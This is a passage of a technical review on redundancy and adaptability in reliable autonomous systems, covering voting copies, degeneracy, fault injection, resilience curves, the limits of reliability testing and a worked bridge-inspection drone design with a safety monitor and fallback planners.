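Such schemes can run out of spares without anyone noticing. Suppose a program keeps three copies of a value, and interference corrupts each copy with a probability of 1% a day. If corrupted copies stay wrong, the majority will be wrong after 100 days about 70% of the time, compared with 63% for a single copy. De Florio mentions an optional step of rewriting all the copies with the majority value. If the program does this every day, the chance of losing the value within 100 days falls to about 3%. The rewriting is a fixed routine, so it hardly counts as adaptability, but without it the extra copies give little protection over a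 long period.

### Adaptation that uses no spare part

The X-15's controller reacted more strongly in thin air and more gently in thick air, using the same control surfaces. De Florio calls this parametric adaptation, because the system changes its settings but not its structure.

The controller needed no extra movement from the surfaces to react more gently, so it did not depend on any unused range of movement they had. Calling that range redundancy in order to defend the first claim would also stretch the term to mean any unused capacity. The claim would then mean little more than that a system already doing its utmost cannot do more.

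The weaker claim that adaptability depends on capacity already in place still holds. In slides on the same theory, Woods (2019) defines adaptive capacity as existing before a disruption makes it necessary. The X-15 had no spare part for this job, but it did have a range of other settings.

### Parts with more than one job

Living things rely on parts whose functions only partly overlap, as well as on the identical copies that engineers often think of as spares. Biologists call this partial overlap degeneracy, the ability of structurally different parts to do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally collected many examples in a 2001 review. In *Degeneracy*, Whitacre and Bender (2009) mention two chemical pathways that cells use to process glucose, each of which can replace the other if necessary.

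*Network, degeneracy and bow tie* illustrates the difference with boats. A twin-engine boat has redundancy in the engineer's sense, while a boat with sails and oars has two different means of propulsion. Contaminated fuel could stop both engines, but the oars still work in a calm that makes the sails useless. The oars can also push the boat off a mudbank, which the sails cannot do.

Degeneracy therefore requires more than diversity. The Space Shuttle's backup program differed from the main one, but its purpose was to take over the same job. A degenerate part does a different job until another part requires support. Some researchers use looser terms for degeneracy, and *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* lists "distributed redundancy" and "functional redundancy" among them.

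People sometimes discover a second use for a part only after another part has failed. NASA's Kepler space telescope needed three of its four reaction wheels, which turn the spacecraft, to point steadily at distant stars. By May 2013 two had failed. Engineers then positioned Kepler so that sunlight pressed evenly on its solar panels, which helped steady it in the direction the remaining two wheels could not control. Kepler observed this way from 2014 until it ran out of fuel in 2018. The panels were built to generate power, and engineers took several months to find and test their new use. The wheeled robot that walked when researchers locked its wheels made a similar change by itself, using its wheels as feet.

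### Identical spares against overlapping ones

Whitacre, Rohlfshagen and colleagues (2011), in *Evolutionary Mechanics*, compared the two kinds of spare in a simulated fleet of military vehicles. Each vehicle could do two kinds of task and divide its time between them. In one type of fleet, any two vehicles shared either both kinds of task or neither, while in the other they could share just one.

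An example with four vehicles and four tasks shows the difference. Each vehicle works for 10 hours. In the matched fleet, two vehicles can do tasks A and B, and the other two can do C and D. In the overlapping fleet, each vehicle can do a different pair of tasks (AB, BC, CD or DA). Both fleets therefore have two vehicles able to do each task.

If tasks A and B need 15 hours each, and C and D need 5 each, the matched fleet falls 10 hours short while its CD vehicles have 10 hours to spare. The overlapping fleet meets the whole demand, because the DA vehicle can work on A and the BC vehicle on B. But if A and D need 20 hours each and the other tasks need none, the matched fleet meets the demand and the overlapping fleet falls 10 hours short, because its BC vehicle can't work on either task.

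Whitacre and colleagues used a program that repeatedly varied the fleets and kept the better ones, judging each by how well it met ten sets of demands. When demands rose and fell in pairs that suited the matched fleets, those fleets reached the best possible score, but the overlapping fleets sometimes fell short. The researchers then tested the fleets on new demands. When these kept to the same pairs, the matched fleets often did perfectly but occasionally did very badly, while the overlapping fleets lost less. When any two tasks could change together, both types did worse, but the overlapping fleets did substantially better than the matched ones.

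When the researchers also prevented the vehicles from changing how they divided their time, both types of fleet evolved to the same poor performance. This is good evidence, within the simulation, that overlapping abilities help only if the system can reassign them.

Whitacre and Bender's 2009 model tested the loss of parts instead of changes in demand. It simulated 16 proteins and eight traits, with each protein able to contribute to two traits. The program deleted genes, let the remaining proteins change what they did, and checked whether performance stayed within 5% of the original. Over 50 runs, the program typically found about 660 survivable combinations of deletions when the proteins' sets of traits partly overlapped, compared with 280 when the sets were identical.

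Much of this advantage came from chains of reassignment. If task A needs help and the vehicle doing C has time to spare, it cannot switch directly to A, because no vehicle in the overlapping fleet can do both A and C. But the BC vehicle can take over B, which frees the AB vehicle for A. Whitacre and Bender (2010), in *Networked buffering*, blocked such chains in their protein model by letting a protein respond only if it shared a function with the one lost. The overlapping systems then did no better than the others.

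The 2009 model also had about 1,900 distinct new forms within one further deletion of the survivable states, compared with 90 for identical sets. Whitacre and Bender see these forms as raw material for evolution, but all of them fell below the required performance, so an engineer might see each one as a way for a machine to fail. Whitacre and Bender acknowledge that such variety creates more ways to fail as well as more opportunities.

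These simulations show how overlapping parts can help, but not how much they would help in a real machine. The simulated vehicles switched tasks without penalty and did both tasks equally well. A real dual-purpose vehicle may be heavier or do each job less well than a specialist, and if it breaks down, it is lost to both jobs. The fleet study also left out the cost of designing many types of vehicle and the savings from buying identical ones. Overlapping fleets took considerably longer to settle into a division of tasks, although most of the benefit came from the first few changes. In *Networked buffering*, Whitacre and Bender accept that identical spares work well in predictable conditions and are easier for managers to understand.

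### Redundancy that adjusts itself

A system can also adapt by changing how much redundancy it has. De Florio describes a version of the memory scheme that adds copies when faults become common and removes them when conditions are calm. If f copies disagree with the majority, the program needed at least 2f + 1 copies to outvote them. With n copies, its safety margin was

(n − (2f + 1)) / n

In this example, the program adds two copies when the margin falls below a threshold of 0.5, and removes two when the margin stays above it for three votes.

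| Vote | Copies | Copies that disagree | Copies needed | Margin | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | None |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 | Add two |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0.29 | Add two |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 0.22 | Add two |
| 5–7 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 | Remove two after vote 7 |

Six more votes without disagreement would bring the program back to five copies. It would later drop to three and then to one, which is too few for a vote, so the designer has to set a minimum number of copies.

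This scheme works if faults build up gradually. If three of the five copies had gone wrong in different ways at vote 2, no value would have had a majority, and the program would have added copies too late. De Florio reports that the scheme fails considerably more often in turbulent conditions. It is also less predictable than using a fixed number of copies, and the memory has to be reorganised each time the number changes.

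Shared faults are worse because they make the system look healthy. If all five copies held the same wrong value, none would disagree and the margin would be 0.80. After three such votes, the program would start removing copies.

De Florio describes a similar scheme for N-version programming that also changes which programs vote. It ranks the programs by how well their answers match the majority's and uses the highest-ranked ones. This should remove a program that is often wrong, but it also penalises programs that are right when most are wrong. De Florio reports only preliminary tests of the scheme.

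A system can instead change how it checks itself. If the Shuttle's last two computers disagreed, for example, they would have to rely on self-tests.

### Are two features enough?

Other writers have proposed lists that differ from Devitt's pair, but most were describing resilience (how a system copes with disturbance) rather than reliability.

Alexis divides resilience into robustness, redundancy and resourcefulness. Resourcefulness includes adapting to change and using the same parts in new combinations, so it largely means adaptability. Robustness differs from both adaptability and redundancy, because a thicker leg makes a robot less likely to break down without giving it a new gait or a spare leg. Alexis also defines redundancy more broadly than Devitt's examples suggest, to include overlapping sensors, methods and strategies. This matters because identical parts can fail from the same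 cause, as when volcanic ash stopped all four of an aircraft's engines.

Chance and colleagues cite Cho and others, who divide resilience into adaptability, fault tolerance and recoverability. Redundancy is one way to achieve fault tolerance, so the two terms are more closely related than they look. Recoverability is a separate property, and its value depends on the job. A web server that fails and restarts within two seconds may inconvenience nobody, but a flight computer that does the same during a landing could cause a crash.

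Some disagreements are only about definitions. Chance and colleagues define robustness to include adapting to new environments, while Alexis says robustness includes reliability. Chance and colleagues also write that Devitt treats both adaptability and redundancy as higher-order properties of reliability, but Devitt describes only adaptability this way.

De Florio lists perception, awareness and planning, plus a measure of how far the system can change these while it runs. The first three are mostly steps in adapting, but separating them is useful because a robot with a spare arm and a plan for using it will still fail if it cannot perceive that its main arm has jammed. Devitt's pair, adaptability and redundancy, does not list detection separately, although both usually depend on it.

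Woods's idea of graceful extensibility differs most from Devitt's pair. It means a system's ability to stretch its capacity to adapt when a surprise pushes it past its usual limits. The opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse at those limits. The important measure is how much capacity remains while the system is busy, and Woods uses the term "saturation" for the point at which none is left.

A system can have both of Devitt's features and still be brittle in this sense. In the fleet simulation, total demand always equalled the vehicles' total available time. Even the best overlapping fleet could only reallocate its effort, so an extra hour of work would have gone undone. The same vehicles with a quarter of their time free could have absorbed it. Overlapping parts reduce the need for idle spares, which may tempt a manager to keep every part busy. Woods warns that organisations under pressure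 to produce can cut the resources that let them adapt, without realising they need them.

Woods also describes a failure in which several adaptive parts each respond sensibly to their own problems but make things harder for the others. If two warehouse robots both leave their posts to pick up the same dropped box, the warehouse has redundancy and adaptability, but both posts are left empty.

The evidence for Woods's theory comes mainly from case studies of people, such as hospital staff coping with a sudden rush of patients. Staff can call in colleagues, postpone less urgent work and decide which goals to give up. Few machines have such freedom, so the theory may apply better to an autonomous system together with its operators than to the machine alone. Kepler was such a system, since the spacecraft had the panels and the engineers worked out what else the panels could do.

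## How can redundancy and adaptability be measured?

Counting spares can mislead, because other parts may be able to do the same job and a single cause may disable every spare. The Kepler telescope's solar panels later helped its reaction wheels to steady it, and volcanic ash can stop all four engines of a 747.

Useful measures are how many faults a system survives, how often it handles a fault correctly, and how often its components fail together.

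### How many faults a system survives

Suppose a robot has three computers, any one of which can control it, and all three run from one battery. The robot survives the loss of two computers but not the loss of the battery, so its guaranteed tolerance is zero faults. A second battery that can also power all three computers raises the guarantee to one fault. The robot would still survive nine of the ten possible pairs of failures, since only the loss of both batteries would stop it.

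Engineers look for such weak points with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the system's failure and works down through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The tree includes only the faults that somebody thought of. Gorman and Payne (2019), in *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*, argue that an ordinary fault tree also does not properly account for a system that confines a fault and then restores itself. They write about unmanned ships, which have no crew to restore them.

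### Breaking the system on purpose

Coverage is the chance that a system detects and handles a fault. Engineers estimate it by injecting faults and counting how many the system handles. Pan and colleagues suggest injecting crashes, omissions (something fails to arrive) and wrong values into AI agents.

Many injected faults have no effect. Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues (2019) explain in *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* that only a fraction of hardware faults become errors, and only a fraction of errors become failures. Suppose engineers inject 1,000 faults: 600 have no effect, the system handles 388, and 12 cause a failure. Coverage is 98.8% if all faults are counted, but 97% if only the 400 that had an effect are counted. Either figure is usable, but an engineer who combines 98.8% with a fault rate that counts only faults that have an effect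 will underestimate failures by a factor of 2.5.

Measured coverage also depends on the mix of faults injected. Suppose a system handles 99.9% of crashes, which are easy to notice, but only 90% of wrong values. If nine in ten injected faults are crashes, the measured coverage is 98.9%. If only half of the faults in real use are crashes, the true coverage is about 95%, and the system mishandles nearly five times the share of faults that it did in the test.

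An injected fault also has to reach the part under test. In the Princeton study of AI agents, automatic retries hid about nine in ten tool faults from the agents. Simulation can also hide problems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes tests of a robot arm for grasping space debris, which had to meet 20 requirements. Monitors detected the injected faults, but the limits of the physical hardware affected some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

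### How often a pair fails together

To measure joint failure, engineers run both components on the same tasks and sort the results. The table shows invented results for 10,000 tasks.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 9,750 | 150 | 9,900 |
| A fails | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

Both components fail on 50 of the 10,000 tasks, a joint failure rate of 0.5%. A fails 1% of the time and B fails 2% of the time, so if their failures were independent, we would expect only two joint failures (0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000). The actual number is 25 times as high. B is still worth having because it succeeds on 50 of the 100 tasks that A fails, though we would expect it to succeed on 98 of them if the failures were independent.

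The ratio of 25 is hard to compare with the ratio for another pair because the highest possible ratio depends on how often each agent fails. Two agents that each fail 40% of the time can fail together at most 2.5 times as often as independence predicts, even if they always fail together. The number of A's failures that B could rescue is easier to interpret.

Joint failures are also so rare that a small test can miss them. If the joint failure rate is 0.5%, a test of 200 tasks will show none more than a third of the time. For systems with more than two components, the bound described earlier uses joint results like these without assuming independence.

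### The curve after a disturbance

Adaptation takes time, so engineers plot a system's performance before, during and after a disturbance. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of disrupted metro services, groups the usual measures of these curves into magnitudes, durations, areas and rates.

Suppose a robot's performance falls suddenly from 100% of normal to 40%, climbs evenly to 90% over ten minutes, and stays there.

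| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the drop | 100 − 40 | 60 points |
| Time to recover | From the drop to a steady level | 10 minutes |
| Level regained | Steady level after the climb | 90% |
| Rate of recovery | (90 − 40) / 10 | 5 points a minute |
| Area lost | (60 + 10) / 2 × 10 | 350 point-minutes |

The area lost is equivalent to three and a half minutes at a standstill, so the robot does 65% of its normal work over the ten minutes.

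These figures depend on when the engineer stops measuring. In *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026) calculate the area up to complete restoration, which this robot never reaches. Its performance does not change between ten minutes and an hour, but over that time the area lost grows to 850 point-minutes, which makes the robot look worse, and the share of normal work done rises to 86%, which makes it look better.

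Strzoda and colleagues also point out that when people mark the stages of a curve by hand, the results depend on who does it. They trained programs to mark the stages instead, using 457 simulations of wireless networks in which up to three of four transmitters failed. The best programs estimated the area lost and the share of performance kept to within 1% on average. On simulations of an airport in bad weather, which the programs had not been trained on, the average errors were between 2% and 10%. But in the network simulations, even the best program recognised the recovery stage much less accurately than the earlier stages.

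In all these simulations the disturbance ended by itself, when the transmitters came back or the weather cleared, so a system could have recovered without adapting. An engineer can measure what adaptation contributes by repeating the disturbance with adaptation switched off. If the robot then stays at 40%, it loses 600 point-minutes in ten minutes, so adaptation saved 250. If it recovers just as well, adaptation made no difference. An engineer can measure the contribution of a spare part in the same way, by running the disturbance with and without it.

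Each curve describes the outcome of one event. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) argues that several curves, from different disturbances, give a better idea of a system's general capacity to cope. *Network resilience* (2020) describes a way to turn such curves into a probability. An engineer sets the largest acceptable loss and the longest acceptable recovery, then estimates how often the system stays within both limits. If a robot does so in 36 of 40 trials, the estimate is 90%, though with so few trials the true figure could be as low as about 79%. This probability is a reliability in the ordinary sense, but it applies only to the kinds of disturbance tested.

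### Changes that nobody announces

If developers know which disturbances a test contains, they can prepare a response to each one, and the test no longer measures how the system copes with surprise. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme to study this problem. According to *NovPhy* (2023), SAIL-ON defines a situation as novel if it violates a stated or unstated assumption in an agent's model of its environment. The same change can therefore be novel to one agent and familiar to another.

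One of the programme's tests used the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports that evaluators, whom DARPA funded separately from the developers, ran trials of 100 games against three standard opponents. During each trial, they changed something about the game and kept the change for the remaining games. They recorded whether the agent detected the change and how often it won.

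A high win rate after a change may mean that the agent adapted, that it was already a strong player, or that the change was harmless. The paper's own agent won 76% of games without any change. It won only 29% under the most damaging kind of change, while the best rival won 43%. It won 94% under another kind, probably because that change made the game easier for it. Under a third kind, it detected the change in only 32% of trials but still won 82% of games.

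A fairer score would compare the agent with a frozen copy that cannot adapt and with a player trained on the changed game. Suppose the frozen copy wins 40% of the changed games, the adaptive agent wins 58%, and the specially trained player wins 70%. The agent has then made up 18 of a possible 30 points, or 60%. This score is meaningless if the change does no harm, so evaluators should leave out such changes or report them separately.

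*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) lists other measures from this field, including how many examples an agent needs before it detects a change and how well it performs in the long run. In the paper's military scenario, an agent gets half marks if it recognises that something is new and understands just enough to justify aborting the mission. This scoring gives some credit for failing safely, which a win rate would not.

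To test agents on a wide range of changes, SAIL-ON's researchers sorted novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) reports that they also graded each as easy, medium or hard. For robots, *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (2026) uses six categories (knowledge, perception, actuation, system, mission and environment), so an evaluation that only breaks a robot's legs tests mainly actuation.

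Such lists make tests fairer but also less surprising, because developers can prepare for every category. Evaluators can publish the categories but keep the specific changes secret and use each one only once. Scores from different years are then hard to compare, because one year's changes may be harder than another's. Running an old, unmodified agent on both years' changes would give some idea of the difference. Even secret changes, like the damage in the robot experiments, are limited to what the evaluators can imagine.

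### What testing can prove

If a system's true probability of failure is p, its chance of completing n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For large n, this bound is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the system fails less than 1% of the time.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. The usual standard for an airliner's flight controls is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show directly that a system meets this standard, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take 342 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The test conditions must also match real use, and the system must stay the same throughout, so the method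 doesn't work for a system that keeps changing itself.

Even if developers fix faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement, testing software to very high reliability can take decades. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) extrapolates from an earlier experiment in which the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six versions of one program. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach one failure in a billion hours, even for a slow system that handles one input a minute. Finding the last bug would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years at a thousand times the normal speed.

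### Why redundant software does not escape the problem

If redundant versions of a program fail independently, the reliability of the whole system can be estimated from tests of each version. Suppose three versions process one input a second and vote on the output, and each fails on one input in a million. Testing a version to that level takes about three million inputs, or five weeks. With independent failures, two or more versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion, or roughly once in 100 million hours. Testing the voted system directly to that level would take about 34,000 years.

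Butler and Finelli object that the shortcut works only if the versions fail independently. If they don't, the failure rate of the same three versions together could be anywhere from zero to about 1% an hour. Five weeks of testing can show that the product of the separate failure probabilities is tiny, but not that the extra term for dependence is also tiny. To show that, engineers would have to observe how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

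A long test without joint failures can be misleading. In one example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, a given pair would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose joint failures instead occur once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have about a 92% chance of showing none. Engineers might then conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

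Experiments can therefore refute independence when joint failures are common, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they cannot confirm it when joint failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli still expect people to use redundant software in life-critical systems, and they consider independence a reasonable assumption for physical faults in well-separated hardware. Their argument has much less force when the required reliability is lower. For example, a company that wants its warehouse robot to fail on less than one task in 1,000 can test the complete robot on 3,000 tasks.

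### Adding proof and prior evidence

Engineers need less testing if they have other grounds for confidence. Suppose a mathematical proof and a careful review justify 99% confidence that a program has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, the fault causes failures at some unknown rate r per hour. After t hours without a failure, the expected failure rate is roughly

0.01 × r × e^(−rt)

A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have been found during the test, and one that causes very rare failures adds little to the total. The expression is therefore at most 0.01/(2.72 × t) for any r. Getting it below one failure in a billion hours takes about 3.7 million hours of testing, or five months with 1,000 copies running at once. The one-in-a-billion figure is an average over what the engineers believe, not a 95% bound. It also depends heavily on the 99% confidence. If the proof and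 review justify only 90%, the test has to be 11 times as long.

A similar argument can limit how often a redundant system is expected to fail. Suppose a complex program fails on one demand in 10,000, and engineers estimate that its backup is so simple that it has only a one in 1,000 chance of containing any fault. Both can fail only if the complex program fails and the backup has a fault, so the chance of both failing is at most about one in ten million per demand. This multiplication holds even when some inputs are harder than others, because whether the backup contains a fault does not depend on which input comes next. It could be wrong if both programs share a specification that contains a mistake, because the same mistake would then cause both to fail.

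These arguments don't refute Butler and Finelli, who concluded that choosing between redundancy and formal proof for such systems must rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. No test can establish the 99%. A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification under stated assumptions. Ariane 5's software failed because an assumption about horizontal speed no longer held.

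Using several methods together can expose some of these wrong assumptions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot that hands table legs to a person and must check the person's gaze, hand position and grip before letting go. Researchers combined formal proof, simulation and physical experiments, and used the results of each to correct the models or requirements behind the others. This improves the evidence but doesn't produce a failure rate.

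### What current proposals measure

Gorman and Payne argue that a reliability measure for an autonomous system must be dynamic, interdependent and potentially emergent. They mean that it must include how the system detects, reacts to and recovers from disturbances over time, how different factors affect one another, and effects that no simple chain of causes explains. They divide resilience into prevention, which reduces how often disturbances cause a loss of function; response, which limits the size of the loss; and recovery, which restores function.

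Prevented failures are easy to overlook because they leave no dip in the performance curve. Suppose two ships each meet 100 storms. One loses power twice, for hours each time, while the other loses power 20 times, mostly for a few minutes. Comparing average recovery times would favour the second ship, even if the first spent far less time without power. Evaluators therefore have to count the disturbances that did no harm. Gorman and Payne offer a concept for such measurements but no data from a ship.

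LENS, the rating framework in Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues' *Evaluation framework for autonomous systems*, has five levels for what triggers an adaptation: nothing, a person, one part of the system, several parts together, or trends in collected data. A committee decides which levels a system satisfies and how much effort it would take to satisfy the others. Under the framework, a higher level is not always better.

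One rating scale was applied to a ventilator that an international team had built during the COVID-19 pandemic. The ventilator met the level for human triggers because it changes mode in response to the patient's breathing, and the level for single parts because it raises alarms about faults such as a blocked tube. It would reach the highest level if it could predict that a patient was about to stop breathing, but adding that ability would take much more work. This kind of rating is useful for planning improvements, but it only lists which abilities a system has and doesn't measure how often they work. A ventilator that changes mode correctly 99.9% of the time could get the same rating as one that manages 90%.

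The proposals from 2026 emphasize performance more. Pan and colleagues add recoverability and governability to the consistency, robustness, predictability and safety that the Princeton team measured in agents. Recoverability includes the average times to detect and repair a failure, and how often a system can return to an earlier state. They note that the field has no agreed definition of failure, so two teams could measure the same agent and get different recovery times.

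*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) compares ten methods for controlling simulated household robots on 400 tasks. It measures recovery cost, which is the extra planning, movement and risk between when a robot goes off course and when it gets back, relative to the work that remained. Reflexion and CoPAL both completed about 56% of tasks, but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times as high, a difference that success rate alone would not show. Recovery cost alone is just as misleading, because ReAct had the lowest recovery cost but completed only 38.5% of tasks.

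The paper also estimates stress capacity, the highest level of disturbance at which a method still meets minimum standards. No method was best on every measure, and a change that helped robots finish more tasks under stress nearly tripled their recovery cost. The results come only from simulation and depend on thresholds the researchers chose and on a language model that judged the robots' progress.

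No accepted measure yet captures how much reserve a system has left after it recovers. Stress capacity comes closest, but it covers only the stresses tested. A Space Shuttle that had lost two of its four main computers could have kept flying with no drop in its performance curve, but the two remaining computers could not have outvoted a fault in one of them. Engineers can look for such losses by injecting another fault after the system has recovered, but a list of 100 faults gives 9,900 ordered pairs to test.

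## How can a designer build both into a system?

Suppose a company wants a drone that inspects bridges and factory roofs by itself in one-hour flights. The designer first has to define what counts as a failure and in what conditions the drone will fly. The designer then lists the hazards, sets a limit on how often each may cause a failure, and removes any single point of failure, meaning a part that could cause a failure alone. Choosing spares, a fallback and the ways in which the drone may adapt should come after these steps, because a designer who starts by buying a second flight controller might duplicate a part that was never the main danger. Finally, the designer causes faults on purpose to test whether the design works.

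The drone and its figures are imaginary, but the calculations use the same formulas as real designs.

### Failure, conditions and hazards

The company allows one uncontrolled crash per million flights, not counting descents by parachute. An unfinished inspection is also a failure, but a much less serious one, so it needs its own, looser limit. A single limit for both would count landing early because something was wrong as heavily as crashing.

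The operating envelope specifies the winds, temperatures, heights and sites in which this limit applies. The drone needs a way to measure the wind so that it can detect when it has left the envelope.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes work on drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no GPS and the drone may lose its signal. The team's list of hazards included flying too close to a surface, hitting equipment, damaging the drone and, at worst, causing a fire or explosion. The team also looked for causes that could make several parts fail together. As a fallback, the drone would retrace its path and land, because a parachute would be little use in a tunnel.

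### The budget for controller failures

Each of the drone's flight controllers fails once in 10,000 flights, or 100 times in a million, which is far too often for the drone to rely on one alone. The designer adds an identical second controller and a switch with 99% coverage, meaning that it detects a failure and changes over correctly 99% of the time. The beta factor is 5%, so 5 of the 100 failures also disable the second controller. The switch fails to handle about one of the other 95. The chance that both controllers fail separately on the same flight adds 0.009 failures per million flights. The pair therefore fails about 6 times in a million flights, which is still six times the limit.

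The designer then adds a parachute that fails once in 100 uses, for reasons unrelated to the controllers. This reduces uncontrolled crashes to about 0.06 per million flights. The table compares this design with others.

| Design | Controller failures that bring the drone down, per million flights | Uncontrolled crashes, per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 100 | 100 |
| Two controllers | 6.0 | 6.0 |
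| Two, with switching that works 99.9% of the time | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Two, with only 1% of failures shared | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Two, with both improvements | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| One controller and a parachute | 100 | 1.0 |
| Two controllers and a parachute | 6.0 | 0.06 |

Without a parachute, the drone narrowly misses the limit even with much better switching and far fewer shared failures. With one controller and a parachute, it barely meets the limit, which leaves no allowance for any other hazard, and it would come down by parachute about once in 10,000 flights. Adding a second controller reduces that to about once in 170,000 flights.

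### What this budget omits

The figure of 0.06 covers only controller failures, and it assumes that the parachute always has enough power and height to open.

Suppose the battery fails once in 100,000 flights and also powers the parachute's release. Every battery failure then causes a crash, which adds 10 crashes per million flights and makes the second controller almost irrelevant. Giving the release its own small battery reduces the added crashes to 0.1 per million flights.

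Height is harder to deal with, because bridge inspections often require flying low. If the drone spends a tenth of each flight too low for the parachute to open, the parachute fails in about 11% of emergencies instead of 1%. Controller failures then cause about 0.65 crashes per million flights and battery failures about 1.1, for a total above the limit. A second battery pack that could power a landing would help more than a third controller.

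The budget also leaves out crashes in which every part works. The drone may fly into a cable that isn't on its map, a technician may load the map of the wrong site, or an attacker may send the drone false commands. A drone that drifts onto a motorway under its parachute could kill someone without breaking the company's limit, so the designer also has to restrict where it flies.

### Identical spares, different spares and a fallback

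Five of the pair's six remaining failures are shared, so a second controller with a different design seems the obvious improvement, but it would be expensive. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues, 2011) cites a study of a real system in which tolerating design faults added 42–71% to the cost of the software, from functional specification to system testing. Another estimate was 60%.

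This drone probably doesn't need it. With a parachute, reducing shared failures to 1% would lower crashes only from 0.06 to 0.02 per million flights. The parachute already provides diversity because it shares no software or hardware with the controllers.

An airliner has no such simple fallback, so Airbus built more diversity into the A320's flight computers. In each computer, two differently designed programs do the same calculations. One drives the control surfaces and the other checks it. If they disagree, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. Four computers can control the aircraft's pitch. They are of two types, from different manufacturers, and run four different programs between them.

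A railway signalling system can respond to some failures by stopping the trains. Powell and colleagues describe the system at Rome's Termini station, where three computers vote. Separate teams wrote the computers' software in different languages. If one computer disagrees with the others, a separate device cuts power to its transmitter. The remaining two must then agree before they can send a command. The system can therefore keep trains moving after one computer fails, but after a second failure it withholds commands instead of guessing which computer is right.

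Some kinds of diversity cost less to build. A system can retry a calculation with slightly altered inputs, or restart the program. This can work because many software faults that survive testing appear only in rare conditions. It would not have helped Ariane 5, whose software failed on every value above a certain size. Retrying and restarting also take time, and a falling drone may not have enough time to restart its controller.

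### What the drone may change

Spare controllers don't help a drone when both controllers work but its surroundings have changed. Suppose it loses GPS on one flight in 200, or 5,000 flights in a million. If it released its parachute each time, the parachute would fail on about 50 of those flights, which is 50 times the limit.

The drone therefore needs to find its way home by other means, such as its cameras and motion sensors. If this works 99% of the time, only 50 flights in a million need the parachute, and about 0.5 end in a crash. That is half the budget and eight times as many crashes as controller failures cause. The designer should spend more effort on this change of behaviour than on a better controller. The change also depends on redundancy, since the drone needs a second way to judge its position.

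Other changes would mainly help the drone finish its work. It could choose a new route around scaffolding, slow down in gusts, or adjust its motors as a propeller wears. A drone with six rotors might redistribute thrust after losing one, if it has enough power left.

The designer then has to limit what the drone can change. The drone may change its route within the mapped site, its speed, and its motor settings within a range that engineers have tested. It may not change its maximum height, the battery level at which it turns back, or the rule that releases the parachute. A separate monitor enforces these limits and controls the parachute, as in runtime assurance. Lussier and colleagues describe a similar device called a safety bag, which intercepts a system's actions and rejects any that break its safety rules.

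Some limits have to change with the conditions. A drone that adapts to a headwind by using more power also uses up the energy it needs to get home. Turning back at 30% charge might be safe on a calm day but too late on a windy one. The monitor therefore needs to calculate how much energy the return flight will take, using a method the adaptive controller cannot alter.

### Giving a robot two planners

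A drone that chooses its own route needs a planner, a program that works out a series of actions to reach a goal. Planners are hard to test because they must handle situations that nobody listed in advance, and a bad plan could send a working drone into a wall. Researchers at LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, tested whether a second planner could make up for faults in the first.

A planner contains a search program and a model of the robot's possible actions and their constraints. Powell and colleagues used the same search program with two different models. One was a mature model that had already worked on a real robot and described positions with coordinates. The other was new and described positions as named places, such as the starting point or the location of a rock.

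A coordinator called FTplan ran one planner at a time and switched to the other if the current one took too long, an action failed, or the plan ended with goals unmet. The robot couldn't find faults just by comparing the two plans, because two good plans can be completely different. FTplan could later return to a planner that had failed, because a good plan may fail through bad luck and a faulty model may work well in other situations. If both planners failed in a row from the same state, FTplan reported that the mission had failed so that the robot could be made safe.

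The tests used simulated planetary rovers, which had to photograph rocks, contact an orbiter at set times and return to the start. The researchers put 28 faults into the mature model and compared a rover that had only this model with one that had both. They tested each fault 48 times, with three runs for each combination of four obstacle layouts and four missions.

The rover with two models missed fewer goals of every kind. When the researchers counted a mission as failed if the rover missed even one goal, the second model reduced the failure rate by 41% on the three easier layouts and by 29% across all four. The fourth layout had long, thin obstacles that often caused even a planner without faults to fail. *Fault tolerant planning*, an article on the same approach, reports no significant loss of performance.

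But a rover with two models, one of them faulty, did worse than a rover with a single fault-free model. FTplan detected a bad plan only after the rover had tried to carry it out, and by then some goals could be impossible to achieve. The design included a program to check plans before the rover acted on them, but the researchers had not built it because doing so is a difficult research problem.

The experiment probably shows the benefit at its greatest, because the researchers injected faults into only one model. The same error about the rover in both models, or a mistake in the search program they shared, could have made both planners fail. For the inspection drone, a simple check that rejects any route through a known obstacle may be a better first addition than a second planner. The check acts before the drone moves and doesn't have to judge whether the plan is good.

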